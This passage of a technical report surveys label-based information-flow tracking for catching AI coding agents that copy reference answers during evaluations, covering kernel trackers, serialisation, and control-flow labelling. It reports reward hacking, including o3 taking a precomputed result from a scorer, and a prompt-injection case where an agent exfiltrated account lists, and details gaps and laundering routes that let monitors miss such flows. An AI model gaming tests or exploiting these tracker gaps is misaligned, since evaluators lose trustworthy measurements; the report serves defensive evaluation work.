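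The exit rule, which passes a process's label to its parent when the process ends, causes more trouble. Suppose the agent runs `wc -l *` to count the lines in every file, including `answer.txt`. When `wc` ends, the shell that started it takes on its label, and every later command inherits the label from the shell. Cui and colleagues describe the rule as deliberately cautious, since it labels the parent even if the parent never uses what its child produced.

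ContractWarden does not restrict a parent process when its restricted child exits, and the parent stayed unrestricted in all 30 test runs. Instead, it tracks *pipes*, the channels through which one program's output usually reaches another. This is more precise, but it misses the exit status, a small number that the child sets and the parent can read.

It also wouldn't help much in the `wc` example. An agent normally reads the output of its commands through a pipe, so the agent would get the label anyway. If the agent's software ran inside the sandbox and contacted its language model over the network, `no_egress` would then cut it off from the model. The testers would have to exempt that connection or run the agent's software outside the sandbox.

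### Labelling on open or on read

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to find out which prompt led to which action. Its tracker captures the agent's messages to its model before encryption and gives each independent prompt a new label. Child processes and written files inherit the label, which can also travel through network sockets. Unlike in Agent-Warden, a process gets a file's label when it opens the file, even if it never reads it.

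This difference matters in several situations. The outcomes below follow from the published rules; the papers don't test them as separate cases.

| What the program does | Label passes on open | Label passes on a successful read |
|---|---|---|
| Opens `answer.txt` to check that it exists, then closes it | labelled | not labelled |
| Opens `answer.txt` and reads it normally | labelled | labelled |
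| Opens `answer.txt` and maps it into memory | labelled | not labelled |
| Opens a shared file, waits for another process to write the answer there, then reads it | not labelled | labelled |

A process that maps a file can read it without calling `read`. A tracker that applied both rules would catch the last three cases, but it would also label the program that only checked whether the file existed. That extra label seems acceptable when the file holds a reference answer, since a submission has little reason to open it at all.

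In one of Bao and colleagues' case studies, an agent installed a job for cron, the system's scheduler, to run later. Cron wasn't part of the agent's process tree, but AgentLoupe used the labels on the files to link the job's network connection to the original prompt. File labels would also help trace an answer that generated code saved in one file and a later job copied into the submission. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels are missing or wrong.

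*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links a model's response to later system calls without using labels. It checks whether the calls came from the agent's process tree, whether they followed the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether they contain text from the response, such as a file name. A second language model then searches the resulting record for suspicious behavior.

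In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made an agent read the system's list of user accounts and send it to a server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the attack with high confidence. The method suits this case because the theft happened in one connected sequence. If one program saves the reference answer in a scratch file and an unrelated process uses it an hour later, there may be no process link, closeness in time or matching text to connect them, but a label on the scratch file still would.

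### From a source to a forbidden operation

Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe record flows but don't block them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with rules that say which operations a labelled process may perform. Its design is based on a study of 64 popular software projects whose repositories contain instructions for coding agents.

The instruction files contained 2,116 separate statements. Of these, 64% were policies that required, forbade or set conditions on the agent's actions, and the rest described the project. A monitor would have to link several events to enforce 16% of the policies, and 81% of the projects had at least one such policy. Many of these concerned the order of events, such as running the tests before committing a change. Others concerned data, as in this example from the study: "Data read from .env must not reach the network."

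Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in a file called `.env`. A file permission can't express the policy, because the program may need to read the file, and blocking the network for everyone would be too strict. ActPlane links the two events with a label. In its rule language, the policy would look roughly like this:

```
source ENV = file ".env"
rule keep-env-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if ENV
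  because "This process has read .env."
```

The first line defines the source. When a process reads `.env`, it gets the label ENV, which spreads through child processes and files. `block` stops a process with this label from opening a connection. The alternatives are `kill`, which ends the process, and `notify`, which reports the violation and lets the process continue.

The rule is stricter than the sentence it came from because it blocks every new connection by a process that has read `.env`, even one that doesn't involve the file's contents. It would also stop a program from sending its access token to the service the token is for. ActPlane lets a rule exempt particular destinations, but the kernel-level label can't be used to check what the program sends there. If the process has also read the reference answer, the testers need a separate rule for ANSWER to stop the connection.

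A rule for the submission file would have `answer.txt` as its source and a write to `submission.txt` as its forbidden operation. The testers might prefer `notify` for this rule, since ending the run would keep them from seeing what the model does next, but they should not let the agent see the notification. ActPlane normally tells the agent which rule it broke, and in one experiment agents then complied after 97.7% of detected violations. This feedback is useful in ordinary software development, but in an evaluation it would change the behavior the testers want to measure and show a cheating model which files they are watching.

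The same experiment compared ActPlane with three systems that check only the commands an agent submits. It used 38 rules and 190 prepared sequences of actions, of which 114 contained a violation. In some of these, the agent broke the rule directly, while in others the forbidden action was inside a script the agent had written earlier or a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. The other systems detected between 34% and 40%, and caught almost none of those in harmless-looking files.

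This is good evidence for watching system calls, because generated code can also read a secret deep inside a script. It is weaker evidence for tracking secrets, because only 95 of the 607 policies that Zheng and colleagues translated into ActPlane's language used a file as a source. Most of the others concerned which commands an agent could run or which files it could change.

ActPlane stores the labels of each process or file in 64 bits. That is enough for ANSWER, TOKEN and a few more, but not for a separate label on every later commit in a large project.

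Process labelling is much older than eBPF. In Flume, as Bajaber and colleagues describe it, a process could send data only to one that already held all its secrecy labels, so programmers had to plan the labels in advance. Asbestos instead let a receiving process pick up the sender's labels automatically, which suits generated code better because nobody knows beforehand what it will do. Zheng and colleagues adopted Flume and HiStar's principle that labels are permanent unless an authorized process removes them. CamFlow, part of a related line of work, records provenance for a whole system. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021), it collects events through hooks in the kernel's security and network-filtering code. Most earlier labelling systems required changes to the kernel or to applications, and eBPF removes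 much of that work.

### Dependency explosion

Permanent labels on whole processes cause a problem that researchers call *dependency explosion*. The tracker doesn't record which input a process used for which output, so it treats every output as dependent on all earlier inputs. False connections accumulate as the process runs.

Suppose an agent keeps one Python session open and runs 100 short pieces of code in it. Each piece saves one result file, and the tenth reads `answer.txt` before saving its result. A separate program later reads each result file in a new process and makes two charts from it. The tracker then labels these files:

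| Files | Labelled ANSWER | Really influenced by the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Results 1 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Result 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Results 11 to 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Charts made from result 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Charts made from results 11 to 100 | 180 | 0 |
| Total | 273 | 3 |

If only the tenth piece of code used the answer, a single read has produced 270 false labels. If the agent writes its submission from the same session, the submission gets a false label too.

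The number of possible connections also grows quickly. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) notes that a process with m inputs and n outputs can have up to m × n flows between them, whereas ideal tracking could reduce the number to about m + n. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the number would fall from 10,000 to about 200.

Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, use a web browser to demonstrate the problem. In their example, a user followed a link in a malicious email and downloaded a harmful program. The browser had been running for some time, and the system log connected the downloaded file to 225 network connections, only one of which led to the malicious site. Choosing the connection closest in time didn't help, because it went to Google.

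Their solution, BEEP, splits a long-running process into *units* of work. Many programs spend most of their time in a loop that waits for a request and handles it, and BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit. It then links an output only to earlier inputs in the same unit, unless it finds a connection between units. All 94 long-running programs that Lee and colleagues examined had such a loop. In the browser example, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 connections to 23 and still identified the correct email.

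*ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) labels these units. When a unit reads a file or receives network data, ProTracer adds the source's label to the unit. It logs all the unit's labels only when the unit writes a file or sends data, so it records where each output came from without storing every read. Another unit that later reads the file gets the same labels.

If each piece of code in the Python session were a unit, the count in the example would fall from 273 to 3, but only because the later pieces don't use the answer. The tenth piece could save the answer in a variable called `key`, and the sixtieth could write `key` to the submission. The sixtieth unit would not read `answer.txt` itself, so the kernel would not label the submission.

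BEEP deals with such cases by finding the machine instructions that pass work between units and recording when they run. It needs training runs of the program to find these instructions, which is practical for a browser, but generated code is new each time. *MPI* avoids training by having people mark the program's tasks in its code, but testers can't do that for code a model has just written. *ProPatrol* (2018) uses the sequence of system calls to identify tasks, such as everything that happens while a browser loads one site. This requires knowledge of how a particular application organizes its work, and generated code has no fixed organization.

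A simpler remedy for a sandbox is to run each piece of code in a new process. Variables disappear when the process ends, so a program has to store the answer somewhere else to keep it, usually in a file that the tracker can label. Lee and colleagues also note that short programs rarely cause dependency explosion, because the whole run usually serves one purpose.

The new processes must not inherit old labels from the agent, or the problem will return. Testers can start each process from a separate launcher that doesn't read command output. The model may still have received the answer through standard output and included it in its next command. Process labels won't show this, so the tracker has to detect the answer when the earlier command prints it.

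ActPlane also suggests limiting the spread by starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels. In an evaluation, only the testers' software should be able to do this, since generated code could otherwise use it to remove its ANSWER label. AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent prompt and records a link to the old one. This helps separate tasks, but an agent can read an answer during one prompt and submit it during the next. To catch that, the tracker would have to follow the link when it checks the submission.

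### What the kernel hooks miss

A kernel tracker records only the events that its developers have written hooks for. In their paper on Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues list three kinds of gap: memory-mapped files, a newer interface for asynchronous file access, and several forms of communication between processes, including pipes, local sockets and shared memory. Some of these are rare in simple programs, but coding agents often join shell commands with pipes, so an answer can lose its label as it moves from one program to the next, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

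ContractWarden, from the same research group, closes some of these gaps. It follows ordinary pipes, named pipes and supported local sockets, and all 570 runs of its 19 security tests gave the expected result. It doesn't cover every kind of device or communication channel. It also treats any process that can write to a file or pipe as having influenced it. A restricted process can therefore label a file or pipe without passing on anything secret, and any process that reads from it then gets the label too.

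Cui and colleagues also ran ActPlane once on each of the 19 tests. It passed nine, and most of the other results were partial passes or failures. One reason was that ActPlane had no check when a process sends data, so a process could open a connection, read a secret, and then send the secret over that connection. The comparison favors ContractWarden, as its developers acknowledge, because they wrote the tests for its goals. But the same gap exists in any tracker that checks only when a connection opens.

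Labels on files can also disappear. Agent-Warden's newer storage method keeps a file's label with the inode record in memory. When memory runs short, the kernel may drop that record and the label with it. The file stays on disk, but the next process to read it gets no label. A restart has the same effect.

The loss is especially serious if the file is `answer.txt`. The testers can guard against this by keeping a separate list of sources and restoring their labels whenever the kernel loads the files again. The list won't include copies that generated code has made. For those, Cui and colleagues suggest storing labels on disk with the files, while P4CONTROL saves its labels to a backup file before a restart and reloads them afterwards.

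The exit rule can also label the wrong process. If a parent ends before its child, Linux assigns the child a new parent, which may be the system's main service manager. When the child ends, Agent-Warden may label that manager instead of the process that started the child. Under the fork rule, every service the manager starts afterwards would inherit the label.

A kernel tracker can't distinguish between two pieces of code that share a process. When o3's routine took the precomputed result from the scorer's variables, it made no system call that would have revealed the copying. The process already held the result for a legitimate reason, so a label on the process would also have marked the output of a routine that computed the result itself. Testers have to run the scorer and the submission in separate processes and pass results between them through a file or channel that the tracker covers.

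## How labels are lost between programs, files and formats

Running the scorer and the submission in separate processes helps a kernel tracker but hinders trackers that label values or bytes. These trackers keep their labels in the memory of one process, so data loses its labels when it leaves that process.

Generated code often splits its own work across processes too, for instance to run a slow calculation with a time limit. Suppose the example program uses a second script, `child.py`:

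```
# main program
key = int(read("answer.txt"))
write("work.json", json.dumps({"value": key}))
out = subprocess.check_output(["python3", "child.py"], text=True)
write("submission.txt", out)

# child.py
print(json.loads(read("work.json"))["value"])
```

The main program, or parent, converts the answer to a number and saves it in a temporary file as JSON, a text format for structured data. The child program reads the file and prints the number. The parent captures the printed text through a pipe and submits it.

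The table follows the answer through three trackers that exchange no labels. The value-level tracker is a modified interpreter with rules for `int` and the JSON functions. The machine-instruction tracker also passes labels from addresses to the values loaded from them, so the ANSWER label survives the digit-table lookup inside `int`. The kernel tracker applies the four rules of Cui and colleagues, with the label starting on `answer.txt`. The entries are based on the trackers' rules rather than a test run.

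| Step | Value-level tracker | Machine-instruction tracker | Kernel tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent reads `answer.txt` | ANSWER on the text | ANSWER on the five bytes | ANSWER on the parent |
| `int` converts the text | ANSWER on the number | ANSWER on the number's bytes | no change |
| `json.dumps` makes JSON text | ANSWER on the text | ANSWER on the five digits | no change |
| Parent writes `work.json` | nothing on the file | nothing on the file | ANSWER on the file |
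| Child starts | no labels | no labels | ANSWER on the child |
| Child reads `work.json` | none | none | no change |
| Child prints into the pipe | none | none | nothing on the pipe |
| Parent captures the output | none on `out` | none on `out` | ANSWER still on the parent |
| Parent writes `submission.txt` | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |

The value-level and machine-instruction trackers both lose the ANSWER label when the parent writes the temporary file. The parent's shadow state still has the label on `key`, but `out` is a new, unlabeled string built from bytes read from a pipe.

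The kernel tracker raises the alarm, but you can infer little about `out` from its label, because the parent process got the ANSWER label in the first step and would have kept it even if the last line had written 50000. If a child process had read `answer.txt` and the parent had only captured its output, the alarm would have depended on the exit rule, because this tracker doesn't follow pipes.

### Why each step drops the label

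On Linux, a program normally starts another one in two steps. The kernel copies the parent process, including any shadow state in its memory, and then replaces the copy's memory with the new program, which erases the copy's labels. Python's `multiprocessing` module can skip the replacement, so its workers may start with the parent's labels, but they send their results back through a pipe as plain bytes without labels.

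The kernel copies the text of command-line arguments and environment variables into the new program's memory without labels, so passing `str(key)` as an argument instead of using a file would also lose the ANSWER label. The testers also have to make sure that the tracker runs in the child process. If the parent starts the compiled program `cat` instead of a Python script, a modified Python interpreter can't track what `cat` does with the data.

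Labels are lost when a program writes data to a file, because shadow state links each label to an object or a memory address, and a file has neither. If the program writes `{"value": 48213}`, the file stores only those 16 bytes, and the next program to read it gets the data without the labels.

*Serialisation*, the conversion of data in memory into a form that a program can store or send, removes labels before the data reaches a file. JSON can represent only text, numbers, true and false, an empty value, lists, and named fields, so a labelled number becomes an ordinary number. Python's `pickle` format can also record an object's class and attributes, so it has room for a label. But when Conti and Russo redefined the methods that `pickle` uses to store strings, the interpreter raised exceptions, so they left those methods out of their library.

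When a program reads the data back, the taint tracker needs a rule for which parts to label. *DjangoChecker* (2020), a tool that looks for security flaws in web applications, labels every string and number inside a list or dictionary that a labelled operation returns. A similar rule for `json.loads` would apply the ANSWER label to the child's `value`, but also to a thousand harmless measurements from the same file.

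Databases and archives hold data from many sources in one file. Suppose a program packs `work.json` and nine unrelated files into one archive, and a kernel tracker puts the label ANSWER on the archive. The process that unpacks the archive gets the label by reading the archive and passes the label to all ten files.

Compression mixes the data more thoroughly. The common gzip format gives frequent characters shorter codes, which don't line up with byte boundaries, so one compressed byte can contain parts of two characters. A tracker with one label per byte has to merge their labels. The codes also come from tables, so the table-lookup problem recurs with every character.

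### Storing labels with the data

A tracker can keep the label by saving it when the program writes the file and restoring it when a program reads the file. The most obvious place is the data itself. A modified JSON function could write

```
{"value": {"data": 48213, "labels": ["ANSWER"]}}
```

But `child.py` is written to read a number from `value`, so it would print the whole inner structure, including the labels. A legitimate program that stored its result this way would fail its tests because of the tracker.

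The tracker can avoid this by keeping labels in a separate record. The digits of 48213 take up five bytes of the JSON text, starting at position 10, so the tracker can leave the file unchanged and store "start 10, length 5, ANSWER" elsewhere. Many file systems can hold this in *extended attributes*, which are small named records attached to a file.

*Improving Application Security with Data Flow Assertions* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes RESIN, a tracker for PHP and Python. Programmers attach a *policy object* to sensitive data. The object is a label that also contains the code for checking where the data may go. When the program writes to a file, RESIN saves the policy objects in the file's extended attributes, with a record of which bytes they cover. When the program reads the file, RESIN puts them back on the same bytes.

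RESIN saves only a policy's class name and data, not its checking code, so testers who used it could change the forbidden sinks for ANSWER without rewriting the labels already on disk.

RESIN preserves labels in databases by rewriting the program's queries. When a program creates a table, RESIN adds a policy column for each data column. It fills in the policy columns when the program stores values and fetches them when the program reads those values. If a program saved the reference answer and its own measurements in the same table, each value would keep its own label. RESIN can't track calculations that the database itself performs, such as adding up a column, because it only tracks operations inside the PHP or Python interpreter. Yip and colleagues list SQL, the language of database queries, among the places where they wanted to add tracking.

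Programs other than the one that wrote a file can also use its stored labels. One PHP library that Yip and colleagues tested kept users' passwords in a plain file that anyone could download through the web server. With RESIN, the modified server reads the policy from the file's attributes and does not send the passwords.

The Python version has 681 lines, compared with 5,944 for PHP. It lacks character-level labels and database storage, but it saves policies with files. In tests on the wiki program MoinMoin, an eight-line rule blocked two known bugs that let users read pages without permission. The rule depended on stored labels, because MoinMoin saves each page to a file and reads it back later.

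With RESIN, `work.json` would keep the ANSWER label, and the child would start with a labelled value. But RESIN only checks labels at pipes and doesn't pass them to the receiving process. The child's `print` would raise an alarm because the example policy bars ANSWER data from standard output. If the testers allowed pipes between the program's own processes, the parent would receive the answer without a label. RESIN also assumes that the application's code isn't malicious, which testers can't assume of generated code.

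Some file systems don't support extended attributes, and the Linux copy command `cp` leaves them out by default. If the generated code runs `cp work.json other.json`, the copy has no label unless a kernel tracker follows the copying.

The testers could instead keep a central list of labelled files, but they would need a way to identify each file. A list of file names fails when a program renames a file. A list of inodes, the kernel's file records, still works after a rename but misses copies. A list of *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from the contents, finds exact copies under any name. But it would also match the submission of a program that worked out the correct answer, 48213, by itself, if `answer.txt` contains the same bytes.

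### TaintDroid's four sizes of label

TaintDroid solves more of these problems in a single system. It is a modified version of Android that reports when apps send private data, such as the phone's location, over the network. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *TaintDroid*, give an extended account of the design, which they first published in 2010. Each label is a set of 32 bits, with one bit for each kind of private data. The designers chose a different label size for each place the data passes through:

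| Where the data is | What shares one label | How the label moves on |
|---|---|---|
| In an app's variables | one variable, or a whole array | the interpreter has a rule for each instruction |
| In the system's compiled functions | the function's result | the tracker sets the label after the function returns |
| In a message between apps | the whole message | the receiving app's library puts the label on every value it reads |
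| In a file | the whole file | the tracker saves the label in extended attributes and restores it on reading |

TaintDroid tracks labels in the most detail inside the interpreter, and the labels become coarser as data leaves it. For compiled functions, it uses summaries of how labels pass through each function. If a function has no summary and handles only simple values, its result gets the union of its arguments' labels.

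Using one label for a whole message worked well for most data but failed for the IMSI, a 15-digit number that identifies a mobile subscriber. The IMSI begins with country and network codes, which Android also uses as settings when it sends other data. If a message contained one labelled code, everything else in it was labelled too, and the label then spread from message to message. Enck and colleagues therefore switched off the IMSI label for their experiments. A grader file could cause the same problem if it contained a task name next to the answer and the program put the task name in every message.

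They later tried labelling individual bytes of a message. Since each label takes four bytes, labelling every byte separately would have increased message size by 400%. They instead attached a list of start positions and lengths, like the record for `work.json` above.

Tests on 30 popular phone apps in 2010 gave direct evidence that labels can pass between processes in real software. Fifteen of the apps sent the phone's location to advertising or analytics servers. An app gets the location in a message from a system service, so the label had to stay attached as the data entered the app and moved through its code. Four of the apps sent the location in a binary format that a simple text search would have missed. The researchers found no false alarms except with the IMSI, the subscriber ID on the SIM card. They couldn't count missed leaks because they didn't have the apps' source code.

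TaintDroid also relies on a restriction that is hard to copy in a Python sandbox. It lets apps use the compiled libraries that come with the phone but not load their own, because compiled code could change the labels. Fewer than 5% of the popular free apps included their own compiled library in 2010. By 2012, 20 apps from the study were still available, and 2 of them failed to run because of the restriction. Python programs depend on compiled libraries far more often, so testers would have to approve a fixed set, and honest submissions that needed any other library would fail.

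### Joining kernel labels to value labels

A kernel tracker covers every program that opens a file, and a value tracker can distinguish the answer from the rest of the file. To combine the two, testers need identifiers that both trackers share, trusted code wherever labels change form, and a rule for data that arrives without a record.

A value tracker may label a secret with the word ANSWER, while the kernel tracker of Zheng and colleagues uses one of 64 bits, so a table has to match the two labels. The labels also have to refer to the same data. Another process may rename a file after a Python program opens it, so the value tracker should attach its record to the open file, which the kernel can link to an inode, rather than to the file's name.

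*AOHP* (2026), an Android-based system for AI agents, gives the agent references to private data, while the operating system tracks the data and checks it before anything displays, stores or sends it. A reference works well as a shared identifier if the agent only needs to pass the data along, but a Python program that calculates with the data needs the actual value.

In the example program, the labels have to change form when the parent writes the file, when the child reads it, when the child prints, and when the parent captures the output. The pipe that carries this output needs the most care. The child may print its text in several pieces, and the parent may read them all at once. The tracker therefore has to match labels to positions in the stream rather than to individual writes. It also has to send the labels separately from the text, or a program without a tracker would read them as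 data.

*Scalable and Cost-effective Data Flow Analysis for Distributed Software* (2023) describes Taint-Exchange, a tool that extends libdft to pass labels between processes and machines through pipes and sockets. It works at the level of machine instructions and targets programs written in C and C++. The standard Python interpreter is a C program, so the tool could in principle carry ANSWER from the child's `print` to the parent's `out`.

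When a program writes data, the kernel tracker can combine what the two layers report:

labels on the written data = the value tracker's report, if there is one; otherwise the labels of the process

The fallback is useful because the kernel handles every write, including those from compiled code or `cat`, so a missing report results in a coarse label rather than none.

An empty report from the value tracker needs more caution. If the process has the label ANSWER and the tracker reports no labels on the data, accepting the report removes ANSWER from the file, which in effect lets the tracker declassify the data. The testers should accept an empty report only if generated code can't alter the tracker's memory or send reports of its own. Otherwise they can keep the kernel's label and save the tracker's report as a note for whoever reviews the alarm.

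The code that changes a label's form must not clear the label too easily. Yip and colleagues suggest that a RESIN programmer may remove a secrecy label when a function encrypts the data, which makes sense for a website that keeps its key secret. But generated code that chose its own key could decrypt the data, so its encrypted copy of the reference answer should stay labelled.

### What to assume about unlabelled data

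Some data will still arrive without a record, for example because a program outside the tracker wrote it or a file system dropped the attributes. The tracker then has to treat such data as either clean or suspect.

Many trackers treat data that enters a program without a label as clean, as libdft does by default with data from system calls. TaintDroid doesn't recognize private data that leaves the phone and comes back in a network reply. Perl's taint mode instead taints all file input, so a value that a script saves in a temporary file comes back tainted, even though the file stores no label.

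The next table compares the two defaults on three versions of the example program. The first copies the answer, as above. The second computes 48213 itself but uses the same temporary file and child process. The third also computes the answer itself, but only after counting the lines in every file, including `answer.txt`. The two right-hand columns show the result when the tracker falls back on the kernel's labels and when it passes value labels on correctly at every step.

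| Program | Unknown means clean | Unknown means labelled | Unknown takes the kernel's label | Value labels passed on at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | no alarm | UNKNOWN | ANSWER | ANSWER |
| Computes the answer | no alarm | UNKNOWN | no alarm | no alarm |
| Counts lines, then computes the answer | no alarm | UNKNOWN | ANSWER | no alarm |

Treating unknown data as clean by default misses the copied answer, while treating it as labelled flags all three programs, including the honest ones, because `out` reaches each parent through a pipe without a record. The testers would then have to review every honest program that used a subprocess. A provenance graph would shorten that review by showing whether any process in the chain had read `answer.txt`.

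Falling back on the kernel's label uses the same information automatically. This fallback doesn't flag the program that never opened the answer file, but it still flags the one that only counted lines. It also misses whatever the kernel tracker misses.

Testers can instead label the data that a program is allowed to use. RESIN supports this because each policy can define how it combines with others. Yip and colleagues give the example of an authenticity label, which a result keeps only if all its inputs had it. If a temporary file drops such a label, the tracker raises a false alarm instead of missing a leak. But constants in the generated code would again start without a label, so legitimate programs would set off alarms too.

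The default can differ between sinks. The kernel's label and a manual review may be enough for a submission, but the tracker should block unknown data at the network, even though this will also stop some harmless requests.

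## Indirect flows and deliberate laundering

Even if a tracker passes labels correctly between processes, files and formats, the variable `hint` still has no label. The program sets `hint` to 1 because the reference answer is greater than 45000, but it doesn't compute the 1 from the answer, so implementing the union rule more carefully won't add the missing label.

### Why the union rule isn't enough

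A decision based on a secret can reveal part of it, as `hint` does, but the usual rules label only data computed from the secret. Code can therefore reproduce the whole secret in unlabelled data by making enough such decisions.

This argument shows what code can do, which may differ from what programs usually do. *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* (2009) argues that indirect flows are often harmless in nonmalicious code, because they can't leak secrets efficiently there, but that a tracker should follow them in malicious code. Generated code doesn't clearly fit either category. No hostile programmer wrote it, but a model trained to get high scores may still write code that takes the answer.

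### Labelling what a decision controls

The natural remedy is *control-flow labelling*, which adds the labels on a decision to everything the program writes because of that decision. For an assignment `x = e`, the rule becomes

L(x) = L(e) ∪ L(c₁) ∪ … ∪ L(cₙ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the conditions of all the branches the program is currently inside. When the program assigns 1 to `hint`, L(e) is empty, but the condition `key > 45000` has the label ANSWER, so `hint` gets it too.

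The tracker normally treats a branch as ending at the first point that every path from it must pass through. After that point, the program runs the same statements whichever way the branch went, so the tracker drops the condition's labels. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) traces this definition to Denning and Denning (1977).

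In *Dytan* (2007), Clause, Li and Orso measured how much difference control-flow labelling makes. Dytan is a tracker for compiled programs that lets its user switch this labelling on or off. They labelled the network data that Firefox received while loading one page or three, and the contents of a large file that gzip compressed. They counted the labelled bytes in memory at the end of each run and averaged the counts over ten runs.

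Dytan labelled between 20% and almost 45% fewer bytes without control-flow labelling. Control-flow labelling also slowed tracking, so that gzip took about 50 times as long as normal instead of about 30.

Clause and colleagues call the missing labels a loss of information. The warning is fair, but they didn't check how much each extra labelled byte depended on the input, so some of the difference may be over-tainting that the simpler rule avoided.

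### Branches not taken

Control-flow labelling can also miss information that leaks when a program skips a branch. For example, a program might set `hint` to 0, then change it to 1 only if `key` is greater than 45000. If the file contains 48213, the program enters the branch and `hint` gets the label ANSWER. If the file contains 12345, the program skips the branch and `hint` stays 0 without a label, even though that 0 reveals that the answer is not above 45000.

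The tracker can't detect this from the run alone, because no assignment to `hint` ran. Clause and colleagues' Dytan therefore examines the program beforehand to find which variables each side of a branch could write to. If only one side writes to a variable, Dytan treats the other side as assigning the variable to itself, so `hint` gets the label whichever side runs.

This requires a list of everything the skipped code could have changed. The list is hard to produce for compiled programs because they often calculate the address they write to, and Dytan covers only the memory locations it can identify in advance. Python has similar problems, since a skipped branch may call a function that the program would have chosen during the run, or pass text to `exec`.

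Russo and Sabelfeld argue in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that this limit is fundamental for trackers that only watch the run and let a variable's label change during execution. Such a tracker must either miss some leaks or reject some harmless programs that a static analysis would accept.

### Labels that spread until they mean little

Control-flow labelling can also produce far too many labels. Hough and Bell demonstrate this with a short Java method that replaces plus signs with spaces. They label each character of the input `Hello+World` with its position, from 0 to 10. Ideally, each output character would carry only the label of the input character it came from.

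The method also throws an exception if its input already contains a space. Because that path exits early, the paths don't meet again until the method ends. Once the method has processed the plus sign, the tracker adds label 5 to every later character, so `World` appears to depend on the plus sign. If the plus sign had come from `answer.txt`, the rest of the output would carry the ANSWER label.

In larger programs, the labels can become useless. Hough and Bell describe a debugging tool called Penumbra, which uses labels to find the inputs that matter to a failure. With control-flow labelling, it marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs. Another tool, ConfAid, reportedly identified almost every configuration setting as a cause of an error when it used a strict version of control-flow labelling.

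King, Hicks and colleagues counted such false alarms in code that handles passwords and encryption (*Implicit Flows*, 2008). Their static analysis of six functions from two Java libraries raised 887 alarms, and they checked by hand whether each reported path could really occur.

| Kind of alarm | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flow | 17 | 0 |
| Indirect flow | 870 | 725 |
| of these, through ordinary branches | 46 | 14 |
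| of these, through five common runtime errors | 757 | 706 |

Ignoring indirect flows would have removed every false alarm, but also 145 of the 162 true ones. Many of the true alarms were minor, such as encrypted output whose length depended on the length of the secret text. King and colleagues did not rate the severity of the alarms.

The five runtime errors include using a missing object and reading past the end of an array. Almost any line of Java can cause one, and a crash reveals that the program reached that line. A runtime tracker wouldn't report errors that never happened, so these rates don't apply directly to an evaluation sandbox. They become relevant again if the tracker is extended to cover branches not taken, because it then has to account for what else the program could have done.

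### Labelling only some decisions

One compromise is to label only the decisions that reveal the most. *DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) adds labels along selected branches. Hough and Bell describe the method as looking for paths that only a single input value can reach. Its aim, according to SoS-VO's *Taint Analysis, 2014*, is to avoid under-tainting when a program transforms data.

A program might convert the character "4" to the number 4 with a branch that runs only for that character. Knowing that the branch ran reveals the exact character, so the number should keep its label. But the branch that sets `hint` to 1 runs for 54,999 five-digit answers, so a tracker that labels only single-value paths would leave `hint` unlabelled.

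Hough and Bell's tracker, Conflux, ends the influence of a branch earlier than the standard rule and has a separate rule for loops. They compared it with other labelling policies in 48 tests based on popular Java programs. In 43 of them, Conflux had the best F1 score, which accounts for both missed and surplus labels.

Hough and Bell consider the link between a decision and an assignment weak if many different conditions could have led to the same assignment. This distinction is useful in debugging, where a programmer wants to know which inputs had a strong effect on a result and can usually ignore weak links. In a sandbox, several weak links together may reveal the answer.

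### Stopping the program at the write

A tracker can also stop the program before the leak occurs. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) describes a check that stops the program when code inside a labelled branch tries to change an unlabelled variable. This check guarantees noninterference without static analysis.

If the answer is 48213, the program tries to change `hint` inside the branch and the tracker stops the program. If the answer is 12345, the program continues and `hint` stays at 0. The program therefore cannot produce an unlabelled 0 in one case and an unlabelled 1 in the other. But someone who sees whether the program stopped can still tell the cases apart. The guarantee does not cover this signal, which *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) puts at one bit, or somewhat more if the program produces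 output as it runs.

The check also stops harmless code. In one example, a function changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, but overwrites it with a constant before returning it. The result is the same whatever the secret is, yet the check stops the function at the first change.

Austin and Flanagan's permissive version lets the program make the change but marks the variable as "partially leaked", meaning that it would have no secret label if the decision had gone the other way. The tracker stops the program only if the program later uses the variable in a sensitive operation, such as another decision. Austin and Flanagan prove that every run that finishes under the strict check also finishes under the permissive one.

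They also propose reducing the remaining stops by having the tracker learn, over many runs, where a program needs extra labels. Developers then release a version with those labels built in. This suits a web application with many users, but generated code may run only once. The program also runs without the guarantee until the tracker has learned the labels.

In a sandbox, testers could apply the check only to ANSWER and the labels on later commits. Programs that never read data with these labels would then run normally. The strict check would still stop a program that harmlessly counts the lines in `answer.txt`, because the count changes inside a loop that the file's contents control. The permissive check would let the program finish if it discarded the count.

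### Accidental loss and deliberate laundering

An answer can reach the submission without its label in several ways, and only some of them involve an attempt to hide it.

*Accidental loss* happens when the tracker mishandles an ordinary operation, such as a call to `int` that drops a label.

*Incidental transformation* happens when a program changes the form of data for reasons unrelated to labels. For example, it might compute a short fingerprint of every file it reads to detect duplicates. If the fingerprint has no label, the tracker can no longer connect it to the original file.

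In *laundering*, a program deliberately passes data through steps that leave the result unlabelled. It may pass the data through decisions, which the usual rules don't track, or through parts of the system where the tracker has no rules. It may put information in the size or timing of its output instead of the contents. It may also alter the labels themselves, or misuse a declassifier that releases more than the testers intended. Published work on malware has found that simple techniques can defeat taint tracking when a program is written to evade it.

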